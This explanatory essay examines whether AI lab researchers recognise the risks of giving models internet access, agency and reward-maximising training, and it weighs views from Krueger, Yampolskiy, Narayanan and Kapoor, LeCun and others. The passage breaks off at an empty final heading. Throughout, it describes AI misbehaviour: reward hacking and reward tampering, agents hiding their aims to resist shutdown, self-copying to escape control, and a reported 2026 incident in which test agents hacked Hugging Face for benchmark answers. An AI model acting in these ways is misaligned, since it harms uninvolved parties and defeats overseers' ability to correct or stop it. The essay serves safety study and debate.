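# Do researchers at AI labs recognise the danger of internet access, agency and metric maximisation?

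## The three practices and what it means to recognise a danger

AI safety researchers study how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Some work on faults in the software people use today. Others work on a larger worry, that people will build AI systems more capable than themselves and then lose control of them, meaning that nobody can correct or stop them. Many writers on the subject consider this an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's power over its future.

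These writers have long warned against connecting a powerful AI to the internet, building it to act on its own, and training it to maximise a number. The labs that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now do all three. One explanation is that many of their researchers do not accept that advanced AI is dangerous. Another is that the researchers know the argument that it is dangerous and think it is wrong. A third is that they think the argument is right and build these systems anyway.

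No single text set out the advice in this form. The closest to an official list is in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023), an essay by the physicist Max Tegmark in *TIME*. Tegmark's "Don't-do-list" for powerful AI has four entries: do not teach it to code, do not connect it to the internet, do not give it a public API (an interface through which other people's software can use the model), and do not start an arms race. Tegmark wrote that the industry had broken all four rules. The list omits agency and metrics, which more technical work warns about. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues at length against all three practices to motivate a different design, an AI that explains the world and takes no actions in it.

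### Internet access and boxing

A model has internet access when it can exchange data with outside computers while it runs. In the mildest form, a search tool fetches pages for the model to summarise. In stronger forms, the model itself clicks, types, sends messages and runs commands on other machines. Boxing, the opposite policy, keeps an AI cut off from the outside world, especially the internet. Engineers approximate a box with a sandbox, a closed computing environment where they run or test a model.

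The argument against internet access is that it gives a system a great many more affordances at once, which is Bengio and colleagues' term for the actions open to it. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no affordances, so they cannot change anything in the world. A sandboxed model has a few, because its operators read its output and may act on it. Limiting a connected model to online actions would restrict it very little, since human hackers do serious damage through a network alone and the leader of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely.

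Some of those actions could also make the system harder to stop. A model with strong hacking skills could copy itself onto many computers, after which switching off the original would achieve little. It could also break into cryptocurrency wallets and use the money to influence people. So if a capable system has goals that its designers did not intend, internet access can make a local fault irreversible. The reason to expect such goals has to come from the arguments about agency and metrics.

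Products with this kind of access were already common by the end of 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent products as of 31 December 2025. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent visits websites for the user from a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, and it requires the user's approval for sensitive steps such as a checkout. Comet, a browser from the search company Perplexity, has no such approval steps and works alone once the user has set it a task. Six of the 30 products identify themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser would, which makes their traffic look human. The researchers found documentation of a sandbox or similar isolation for only nine products, but they relied on public information, so the true number may be higher.

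Early safety writers generally did not trust boxing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe the old debate in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, a supplement to their book. They recall that fifteen years ago sceptics raised the idea of the box, arguing that nobody would be foolish enough to give an advanced AI much freedom. The reply was that an AI under a dozen metres of concrete is safe but useless, because anyone who wants a new technology from it has to carry out its instructions. If the AI may talk only to Alice, and she builds things at its direction that she does not fully understand, it can act on the world through her. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom came to a similar view, holding that even minimal channels of communication cannot fully guarantee safety, while complete isolation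 gives up the benefits.

This reply leads to an objection to the internet warning. If a system would be dangerous with internet access, it is already dangerous without it, because somebody may connect it later, on purpose or by accident, without changing the system itself. On this view, the important decisions are whether to build the system and how to give it safe goals, and the network connection is a detail. A researcher who reasons this way can connect models to the web every day and still take the danger seriously.

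The objection is strongest for a system clever enough to escape any box. For weaker systems, *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) acknowledges that boxing may remain useful, even if it cannot hold a highly intelligent AI. People who store dynamite likewise keep matches away from it. The comparison with dynamite also fails for training, because a model that learns by acting on live websites may acquire there the skills that make it dangerous, whereas dynamite has all its explosive power when it leaves the factory.

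### Agency and instrumental convergence

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions with tools such as a browser or a command line. Safety writers used to contrast agents with "oracles", which only answer questions, and some argued that oracles would be safer.

Agency comes in degrees. Staufer and colleagues counted a product as an agent only if it met four conditions. It had to work with little supervision, use tools at least three times to carry out a general request without step-by-step instructions, be able to change things on a computer, and handle vague instructions across different tasks. They graded autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only watches. Chat assistants mostly fell between levels 1 and 3, and browser agents at 4 or 5. With Comet and the agent from the company Browser Use, a user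 cannot easily intervene before the agent has finished.

The main argument against powerful agents goes back to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that a system with a harmless goal may still do harm. He reasoned that advanced goal-seeking systems of any design will tend towards the same behaviours, including protecting themselves and acquiring resources. The thesis that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means is now called instrumental convergence. With later writers' additions, the argument runs as follows.

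1. An agent chooses its actions by how well they serve its goal.
2. Some means serve almost any goal. An agent that someone has switched off completes nothing, and one with more money, computing power and information can complete more.
3. A capable enough agent will therefore tend to keep itself running and to gather resources, although nobody gave it those aims.
4. People can switch the agent off or change its goal, and they need many of the same resources. Their control becomes an obstacle to it.
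5. As long as people are the stronger side, such an agent does better by hiding its aims than by resisting openly. Good behaviour in tests is then weak evidence of safety.

This does not involve malice. Tegmark compares it to the extinction of the West African black rhino, which people caused because they had other uses for its habitat and horns, not because they hated rhinos.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, criticises the argument, summing it up as the claim that for a goal-seeking machine the end always justifies the means. It also dismisses as misguided a popular article that drew on the argument. Omohundro's own wording is more careful than that summary. He describes the drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which leaves open how hard it is to counteract them.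 Bengio and colleagues point to experiments in which models showed such aims, but the experimenters had arranged the conditions to bring them out. The results show that the behaviour is possible but give little idea of how often it would occur in ordinary use.

Omohundro was also describing a different kind of machine, one that improves itself and comes to approximate rational economic behaviour. Today's language models start by learning to continue text that people wrote. Bengio and colleagues see this as a second route to the same danger. People are agents who want to survive and are sometimes willing to deceive, so a model that imitates them may reproduce those traits without going through the five steps.

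### Maximising a metric

A proxy metric is a measurable number that stands in for what the designers want, such as a test score or user approval. Labs train models on such numbers through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In the textbook version, training searches for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that has the highest expected value of

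r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The reward may come from a person who rates the answer, from a second neural network that predicts such ratings, or from an ordinary program, such as one that runs the model's code and counts how many tests it passes. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers use reinforcement learning in most state-of-the-art systems. This training takes place before release, so users of a browser agent never see it.

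Nobody can write down everything they want. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and forgot about his food and his daughter. If designers want A but can only measure B, training strengthens whatever raises B. Much of that will also raise A, but some of it will raise B without raising A. This is called reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the proxy metric without doing what the metric stands for. Companies do something similar when they pay lawyers to find tax loopholes.

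A more capable system finds more of these loopholes, including some that its designers never imagined. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Past a certain point, the measure keeps rising while progress towards the intended goal gets worse. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a story, probably invented, about a factory that made masses of tiny, useless nails when its quota was set by number and huge, useless ones when it was set by weight.

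An agent trained on a correct metric can still learn the wrong goal. In one experiment, researchers trained a video game agent to collect a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still ran to the end.

Getting from cheating to loss of control takes further steps. Bengio and colleagues compare a model in training to a bear cub that performs tricks for fish. Once grown, the bear can simply take the fish. Similarly, a model that understood its own training might gain the most by seizing the mechanism that gives out the reward and then preventing anyone from taking it back. Bengio and colleagues cite a theoretical result that this is the best policy for long-run reward, under assumptions they call mild, but training may not find this policy. The evidence is also stronger for reward hacking, which they describe as now commonplace, than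 for tampering with the reward itself, which had appeared, when they wrote, only in weak forms and in scenarios that researchers had engineered. A capabilities researcher, whose job is to make models more able, can therefore encounter reward hacking regularly and regard it as a bug to fix.

### How the practices compound

When developers tell an agent to get the highest score it can on a test, the metric gives it no reason to prefer honest work, because copied solutions score the same as its own. A model that could only answer questions might at worst suggest cheating, but an agent can search for the solutions, try a password on a locked page, and try something else if that fails. Inside a sound sandbox, it can reach only the test machine. With internet access, it may break into another company's server to get the solutions, even though that company had nothing to do with the test.

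Something close to this happened in July 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI says AI models escaped control, hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models got onto the web and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, to look for the answers to a benchmark.

The agent in the example does not need to want survival or power. Instrumental convergence becomes relevant only if the agent also finds that its score depends on, say, disabling a monitor or getting more computing time. The example therefore supports a narrower claim than the existential one, and people who doubt that AI could end humanity may readily accept it.

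### Four senses of "recognise"

To say that a researcher recognises these dangers can mean four things:

- The researcher has heard the argument, well enough to give its steps and not just its conclusion.
- The researcher accepts it for future systems, and expects that a much more capable AI, built in these ways, would be dangerous.
- The researcher thinks that it applies to today's models.
- The researcher acts on it, for example by adding safeguards, turning down a project or arguing for delay.

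Jacob Hilton, then an employee of OpenAI, distinguished knowing an argument from accepting it when he wrote, in the discussion of *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, that the company's leaders knew most of their critics' arguments but had come to different conclusions. On his account, they rejected the critics' conclusion only in part. This was an employee's view of the people in charge, and others in the discussion doubted it. One told a second-hand story about a very senior figure at OpenAI who needed a basic idea of the field explained. Another asked why the leaders would go on building the technology that causes existential risk if, as Hilton said, they did not dismiss that risk. This commenter assumed that people who accept the risk will act on it, and specifically that they will stop.

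People can also take a precaution without accepting the case that a practice is dangerous. An engineer may put an agent in a sandbox out of ordinary concern for computer security, with no thought of future superhuman systems. A researcher may also accept the case against one practice and not another. Anyone persuaded by the dynamite comparison will worry about building powerful agents but care much less about whether those agents have internet access.

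Different kinds of evidence are relevant to different senses of "recognise". A survey question about the chance of extinction measures what people believe about the future. A product launch shows what a company does, but it is weak evidence of what its staff believe.

### Four groups

The phrase "AI researchers" also covers several groups, and Tegmark moves quickly between them in his essay. He cites a survey in which half of "AI researchers" gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and he complains of denial among experts on AI and AI safety. He then credits company leaders with the best intentions and quotes the worst case described by OpenAI's Sam Altman, "lights-out for all of us". None of these statements shows what the staff who train the models think.

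People who publish machine-learning papers are the easiest group to survey, since their names and addresses are public, but many work at universities or at companies that do not train the largest models. The puzzle most concerns capabilities researchers at the leading labs, because they build the browsing tools and design the rewards. Many safety researchers at the same labs chose their job because the danger already worried them, so their opinions are a poor guide to what their colleagues think. Executives decide what the company trains and releases, and they speak publicly to investors and governments as well as to scientists.

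Job titles are an imperfect guide to what people believe. One participant in the discussion of Hilton's post said that a sizeable group at OpenAI had joined because they cared about safety, and that they worked in many roles, often as engineers. The participant gave the example of Dario Amodei, who had led much of OpenAI's capabilities research, disagreed with how the organisation was run, and left to found Anthropic with some of its researchers and engineers.

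## The view that many researchers have not taken the danger in

Researchers at the labs may be unconcerned because they have never properly considered the argument that advanced AI is dangerous. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, knew the argument that AI systems would seek power and resist being switched off, but he assumed that the experts had good reasons not to worry until ten years among them changed his mind. In *Why do some AI researchers dismiss the potential risks to humanity?* (2023), an essay for *New Scientist*, he wrote that some researchers dismiss the risks mainly for "cultural and historical" reasons, and that AI researchers were often ignorant of the arguments for existential risk.

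Krueger tells the story at more length in a series of posts, *Diary of a Doomer*. When he joined a deep-learning group at the University of Montreal in 2013, he thought the experts might have good reasons for their calm, might be looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or might not have thought about it. He found that a few were looking forward to it, but most had not thought about it. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen once superhuman AI arrived, Krueger said it would eat the earth, and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

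By about 2016 Krueger's colleagues were more polite. He recalls that when strangers at conferences asked what he worked on, he would say he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone. They would say that was cool and describe their own work on computer vision. He felt they were treating him like a member of a cult.

These are a campaigner's memories, mostly of academics and conferences around a decade ago. They are good evidence that this indifference existed among the people who developed deep learning, but weaker evidence about the staff of OpenAI or Anthropic today. So the view depends a good deal on whether the proposed causes still operate inside the labs.

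### Failed predictions

AI research has gone through several periods of lost funding, known as AI winters. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) recounts the usual explanation, that researchers had promised too much and disappointed their funders. According to Krueger, by 2012 most researchers had responded by narrowing their ambitions to specific tasks such as autonomous driving, and had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence.

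When outsiders raised that question again, researchers regarded it as science fiction. Krueger recalls that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) annoyed virtually all of them. Yoshua Bengio, one of Krueger's supervisors, said at the time that the worries came from people reading too much science fiction. He later co-wrote the 2025 paper against all three practices. Stuart Russell was harder to dismiss as an outsider because he had co-written the main AI textbook, but deep-learning researchers discounted him as a representative of an older kind of AI.

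This explanation fits the academics of 2012 better than the lab staff of 2026. OpenAI and Google DeepMind openly aim to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, so people who take jobs there are unlikely to think the idea disreputable. Their teachers, who dismissed the technology, may have taught them to dismiss the danger too, but that would not explain why they kept doing so once the technology began to work.

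### Specialised knowledge

Another proposed cause is that researchers can be skilled at building models without knowing the arguments about their safety. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021) calls many of the best-known sceptics the "wrong experts" because knowing a great deal about computer vision or neural networks does not make them experts in safety, just as an expert on cement need not know where to put a building's emergency exits. He adds that many commentators seem unaware of the literature on AI risk, while others have met only its weaker arguments and reasonably found them unconvincing. He also suspects that sensational press coverage has made researchers averse to anything that reminds them of the *Terminator* films.

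Philosophers call people who make judgements outside their own field epistemic trespassers. The Prindle Institute (2023), an ethics centre, gives the example of James Cameron, the director of *The Terminator*, who said he had warned everyone about AI risk in 1984. Yampolskiy accuses AI researchers who comment on safety of this, and deep-learning researchers made much the same charge against Bostrom, whose book they dismissed as "philosophy".

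One of Yampolskiy's own examples fits his view poorly. In 2009 a panel of the AAAI, a scientific society for AI research, reviewed earlier writing on the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. Its members remained sceptical about this and about large-scale loss of control. Their conclusion may not be worth much now, because the panel met before the rise of deep learning and five years before Bostrom's book, but they had considered the arguments that existed then and had not accepted them.

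### Trust in present systems

Researchers may also have heard the argument and given it little weight because it relies on thought experiments. In a series of posts that includes *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt contrasted two ways of thinking about the risks. The engineering approach starts from faults in existing systems that are already serious or likely to get worse. The philosophical approach starts from very advanced systems and uses thought experiments, such as Bostrom's story of an AI that destroys everything of value in order to make paperclips.

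People who take an engineering approach to AI and people who take a philosophical one can agree that systems with the wrong objectives are a growing problem. An engineer will think of Facebook's recommendation system, while a philosopher will think of the conceptual arguments in *Superintelligence*. The philosopher is more confident that the problem is big and thinks it could threaten humanity's existence. Steinhardt estimated that the default in machine learning is to rely about 95% on empirical evidence and 5% on philosophy, and recommended something closer to an even split.

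Krueger likewise wrote that researchers often dismiss the concern that an AI system would kill everyone because no safe experiment can show for certain whether it would.

Steinhardt started out mostly on the engineering side, but he uses the history of engineering to argue against relying on the engineering approach alone. His post *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* argues that increases in scale have repeatedly produced new kinds of behaviour. Machine learning is an example, because people had discussed it since the 1950s but it became a dominant approach only in the 1980s and 1990s. Anyone who extrapolates smoothly from current models should therefore expect to miss something. He also thinks that philosophers underrate data and that well-chosen experiments on current systems can reveal a lot about future ones.

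This explanation only partly fits the view that researchers have not taken the danger in. An engineer may be able to give every step of the argument and still set it aside because nobody has observed the conclusion, which is close to considered disagreement. This cause is also the most likely to weaken with time, because people who trust only evidence from present systems can now look at the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

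### Careers and self-regard

Yampolskiy's last explanation is conflict of interest. Researchers' salaries, stock options and reputations depend on AI being developed without obstruction, which makes it hard for them to accept that their product may be unsafe or need regulation. He quotes the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to make a man understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. He also compares the industry to tobacco companies, which assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe, and to oil companies, which denied the link between fossil fuels and climate change.

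The comparison with oil companies supports a different claim from the Sinclair quotation. Sinclair describes a man who does not understand, but Yampolskiy says the oil companies knew better. If AI researchers are like the oil companies, they understand the danger and are keeping quiet about it.

Money may not be the only motive. Yampolskiy cites the risk researcher Seth Baum's suggestion that superintelligence threatens people's self-worth, so some reject information about it even if it is true. Krueger describes a related reluctance among the pioneers of deep learning, who had spent years as underdogs and were asked to consider whether success was bad just as their methods began to succeed.

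Self-interest cannot be the whole explanation inside the labs. Safety researchers there also draw salaries and hold stock, and many of them are worried.

### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that the people who produce a technology are fairly uncertain about it, people somewhat further from the work are less uncertain, and people furthest away are the most uncertain. His history of nuclear missile guidance, *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), draws on 140 interviews with engineers, officers and defence officials, and *The Certainty Trough* (1998) describes the pattern in general terms.

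- **The makers** are fairly uncertain. As the sociologist Harry Collins (1997), in *Expertise*, explains, people very close to the research front know the many points at which an experiment or a theoretical argument could be wrong.
- **Committed users**, one step away, are the most certain. They rely on the makers' results without seeing how the makers arrived at them.
- **Opponents and supporters of a rival technology** are the least certain. Barry Goldwater, a US presidential candidate in 1964, favoured bombers and made the doubtful accuracy of missiles a campaign issue.

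Applying this to AI labs takes some guesswork. Capabilities researchers make the models, so they should doubt them more than investors, sales staff or enthusiastic customers do. A researcher who regularly sees training reward the wrong behaviour has more reason than any customer to know how imperfect the designers' control is. This counts against the view that the builders are the complacent ones.

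But safety researchers produce most of a lab's knowledge about safety. An engineer who builds a browsing tool relies on their test results and is committed to the company's success. That puts the engineer at the bottom of the certainty trough, where people should be most confident that somebody has the problem under control. Read this way, the trough supports the view that many researchers have not taken in the danger.

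It also matters what the doubts are about. MacKenzie's engineers were unsure how accurately a missile would hit its target, which is a separate matter from whether anyone should build it. Similarly, a researcher who watches a model fail at simple tasks all day may conclude that it is too weak to threaten anybody, and so worry less about losing control of it.

The trough has critics as well. Myanna Lahsen studied climate modellers and found that they were sometimes worse than users at identifying their own models' shortcomings. She also found it hard to separate producers from users, because the models came from many places at once. Large AI models raise the same difficulty. A reading group's blog post, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), objects that the graph presents political differences as differences in distance. Goldwater doubted the missiles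 mainly because of what he wanted from defence policy, not because of his distance from the laboratory. The outside critics of AI labs have commitments too, so their greater doubt is not automatically better informed.

### Causes and truth

The main objection to this view is that explaining why people hold a belief does not show it is false. A researcher who has read nothing about AI risk and owns a lot of stock may still be right that the risk is small.

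One can tell such a story about the other side too, since safety researchers are paid to study a danger. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) scrutinise the believers by reviewing the tacit assumptions behind claims of existential risk. In her post *Resistance Isn't Denialism* (2026), Bender complains that AI's promoters use the word "denialism" to dismiss people who oppose the technology as merely frightened or badly informed. She is defending critics of the industry, not researchers who doubt existential risk, but her complaint applies equally well to Yampolskiy's use of the word.

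Yampolskiy defines AI risk denial as unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus, and cites open letters with thousands of signatures as evidence of that consensus. Yet when sceptics claim that most AI researchers are not worried, he replies that truth is not decided by vote, and that 2 + 2 would not be 5 even if every mathematician believed it. That argument applies equally to the open letters. He grants that the evidence about superintelligence is weaker, and calls doubt about it "skepticism" instead of denial. His definition of denial also includes people who fail to act on the science, even though they have plainly heard the argument and accept it.

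The causes of a belief affect how much other people should rely on it. Before he entered the field, Krueger took the experts' calm as a sign that they had an answer. If they were calm because they had never examined the question, their calm was not evidence either way about the danger, and he had to judge the argument for himself.

### What the view predicts

If many capabilities researchers have not taken in the danger, they should be unfamiliar with the arguments. For example, they should be unable to explain instrumental convergence, including why a system with a harmless goal might resist being switched off. In a 2025 survey, Severin Field asked AI experts about this kind of familiarity. Asking researchers only for the probability of extinction cannot show whether they know the arguments, because someone who gives a low answer may have studied them or never encountered them.

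On this view, researchers who have read more about the danger should also be more concerned. Yampolskiy states this most firmly, writing that a sharp mind can hardly study the best literature and remain unconvinced, and that education seems to be the only remedy. A test of this claim has to define in advance what counts as studying the literature, because otherwise a believer can always say that an unconvinced reader did not read carefully enough. A correlation between reading and concern would not be enough, since people who already worry are more likely to read about the danger. Knowledge also does not always move opinion in the same direction. *Does "distance lend enchantment"?*, a study of American attitudes to deepfakes, notes that better-informed people are more positive about some scientific and technological issues and more critical about others.

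Reading should change researchers' minds if they are unconcerned because they specialise, but it should do much less if the cause is their salaries, which they will still have afterwards. Yampolskiy blames both specialisation and salaries, and still recommends education.

Bengio's history fits the prediction only in part. After *Superintelligence* came out, he and Krueger argued about it in an email thread of 66 replies, 11 of them from Bengio. Bengio soon went from calling the worry nonsense to calling it valid but not pressing, and he held that view for some time. Krueger thinks the next big change in the field came when researchers saw from large language models that the problems were real. Experience with the systems may therefore have changed researchers' views more than exposure to the arguments did.

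Finally, if this view is right, the labs' own documents probably do not mention the danger. A company whose staff had never considered loss of control would discuss only a new browsing agent's speed, accuracy and ordinary security. If the documents do discuss loss of control, somebody at the company knows the argument, though perhaps only the safety team that wrote the passage. An omission would be hard to interpret too, because according to Yampolskiy, some people in the field prefer not to discuss AI risk publicly for fear of losing funding or attracting regulation.

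## The view that researchers have considered the danger and disagree

A researcher can know every step of the argument that advanced AI is dangerous and still think it is wrong. People often confuse two versions of this disagreement. Some researchers deny that AI will become uncontrollable. Others expect future systems to be dangerous but think that developers can safely release today's systems and will learn more by releasing them than by isolating them.

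A researcher who denies the danger has no reason to treat a much more capable agent differently, apart from ordinary security, but one who relies on today's models being weak will have to change course at some point as models improve.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the most detailed case for denying the danger. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. They expect it to change society profoundly, as electricity did, but to remain under human control.

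1. AI does most of its good and harm when people put it to use, not when a lab develops it. Companies, regulators and users therefore have many chances to intervene.
2. Organisations trust a system with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or steals them, its owners will shut it down and redesign it.
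3. People can control a system without first solving alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its designers intend. They can monitor it, restrict its access, make its actions reversible and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold.
4. Companies have a commercial reason to do this, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using. Regulation can fill the gaps.
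5. A catastrophe caused by an AI with the wrong goals is therefore a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the last step with the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. No measurement is likely to do the same for the chance of a nuclear war in the next decade, so Narayanan and Kapoor do not call that risk speculative. In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that control without alignment does not seem particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthrough.

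Their argument does not defend everything the labs do. They say that training an agent to maximise a single objective over a long period notoriously leads to misalignment, and give the example of a boat-racing agent that circled indefinitely to hit the same targets instead of finishing the race. They think such agents would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. They also warn that companies will always be tempted to let AI carry out large tasks from start to finish, which makes it harder to understand and control. They recommend "least privilege", the security principle of giving a program only the access it needs, so a lab that lets an agent browse the web freely without approval steps is ignoring their advice.

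### When the tool becomes an agent

The best reply is that labs are turning the tools into agents, and that the controls in step 3 may not contain an agent that is good at getting round them. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, makes this case in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It agrees that control is valuable while AI is near human level, because it gives people time to find something better. But it compares ordinary computer security with espionage. An intelligence agency may have excellent security and still has to check that its own staff are not working for the enemy, since no technical barrier makes their loyalty irrelevant.

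The reply also disputes step 2, arguing that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, not the most careful ones. Its example is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. After an untested update, Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". The company briefly took it down and then restored it, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions.

AI Futures Project doubts that nuclear war belongs in a different category from speculative risks. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. The group also recalls that in early March 2020 some people considered a global pandemic too uncertain to worry about. Even if the category of speculative risks makes sense, being very unsure whether something is safe is no reason to treat it as safe.

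Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer the reply point by point, saying that it mostly did not address their argument. They conceded in their guide that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. A participant in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Narayanan would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Companies were already selling highly autonomous browser agents by the end of 2025. Those products may or may not meet his standard, but his confidence evidently depends on what such products can do.

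The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a harder case for step 1. According to the essay *Models Don't Go Rogue* (2026), about 95% of the agents involved came from an internal OpenAI model that the company was testing. An outside company was harmed during development, before any customer could try the model on something unimportant. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that OpenAI had failed to apply the controls they recommend. They know the arguments, and they responded to the summer's events with more than 13,000 words in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), which they offered as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

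### Yann LeCun

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He was chief AI scientist at Meta and has since founded AMI Labs. He is the only one of the three who is not deeply worried, as Forlini (2026) points out in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. In that interview, published on 1 October 2026, LeCun said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and had "zero concerns" about the summer's incidents.

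In Seoul on 12 October, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction, according to the Korean journalist Park Ji-eun (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*. He said that today's AI, outside mathematics and software, only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, and that it does not understand the physical world well enough. In his view, a robot that could cope with situations it had not trained for would need a completely new kind of system. He thinks a superhuman system cannot suddenly appear and take over, because AI advances gradually in many fields. With proper safety standards, he considers AI safer to build than jet aircraft.

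He blames the incidents on bad engineering. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini. He added that the sandboxes were leaky and badly designed, and that many labs do not understand cybersecurity.

This is a serious diagnosis of what went wrong in July, but it is less reassuring than LeCun suggests. His exception for mathematics and software is large, because hacking is a software skill and does not require understanding the physical world. And the warning about metrics is precisely that a system will do what its designers asked instead of what they wanted. The comparison with jets also has a weakness, because the OpenAI agents broke into another company's computers to find out how to pass their test, and a jet engine does not look for ways to pass its inspection.

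### The case for iterative deployment

Researchers who accept that future systems will be dangerous can still defend releasing current ones. Under iterative deployment, developers release successive models to the public so that they can find problems while the systems are still weak. The argument for this approach has four steps.

1. Some faults appear only when real people use a system for real purposes.
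2. Today's systems are too weak to cause harm from which people could not recover.
3. If each model is only a little more capable than the last, what developers learn from one will mostly apply to the next.
4. Developers and the public can therefore correct mistakes as they go, and will be better prepared for powerful systems than if those systems came out of an isolated laboratory all at once.

There is good evidence for the first step. AI Futures Project quotes Narayanan and Kapoor on a tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Forecasts are not a good substitute for experience either. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the effects of sycophantic chatbots on some users' mental health surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that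 many people had predicted did not happen.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan use the early internet as an example of how recovery can work. Computer worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and society responded with better browsers, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, without restricting access to computers or the internet. They admit that this transition was painful and that the transition to AI will not be smooth by default.

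Learning in this way works only while people can reverse the failures. A company can repair a computer after a worm, but it cannot learn from a mistake that leaves nobody able to correct the system. So the argument depends on the second step, which becomes less certain with each more capable model. The July attack was reversible. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) explains that the agents reached the internet but did not copy themselves out of OpenAI's infrastructure. Their weights, the numbers that make up a model, stayed on computers that OpenAI could switch off.

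Critics think this was partly luck. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, argues in *'Warning shots' for AI* that the agents might have done far more damage if they had chosen a more critical target with weaker security, such as a hospital. It adds that companies have already trained much more capable systems.

The third step also has a problem. If capable agents hide their aims while people are more powerful than they are, as the argument from instrumental convergence predicts, a long record of safe deployment is weak evidence that the next model will be safe. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay calls such deception a "mere engineering problem", which developers already test for, and argues that better AI will also make it easier to detect. That may be right, but the case for iterative deployment then relies on detection methods keeping pace with the models, which releasing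 more models does not guarantee.

### Concern as the product of a community

Sociologists offer another reason a well-informed researcher might not be alarmed. Concern about existential risk may come from one community with its own habits of reasoning, which outsiders do not find convincing.

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how the AI safety community forms and maintains itself through online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. Its foundations include effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. Funding helped the community spread, notably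 from the Future Fund, the grant-making body of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, before FTX went bankrupt in 2022.

Their introduction describes a hypothetical student who joins a reading group, finds the online forums, takes a job building language models and reads the community's safety papers in the evenings. The student learns the arguments while also gaining friends, a career and a moral outlook. A colleague who never joined might read the same papers and see no reason to accept their assumptions.

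The study can show how the concern spreads and why people who share it tend to cite the same evidence. It cannot show that the concern is mistaken, just as researchers' salaries cannot show that they are wrong to be calm. It also cannot show what most capabilities researchers think, because Ahmed and colleagues studied the people who worry and deliberately did not explore other groups in depth. The idea of a single community also needs some care. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts in 2023 and early 2024, asked them to give their own views without deferring to others, and found them more divided than outsiders tend to assume.

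Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that these researchers escaped some of academia's faults by working outside universities, but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. If so, an outsider may have good reason to distrust their conclusions.

### The sceptics of 2026

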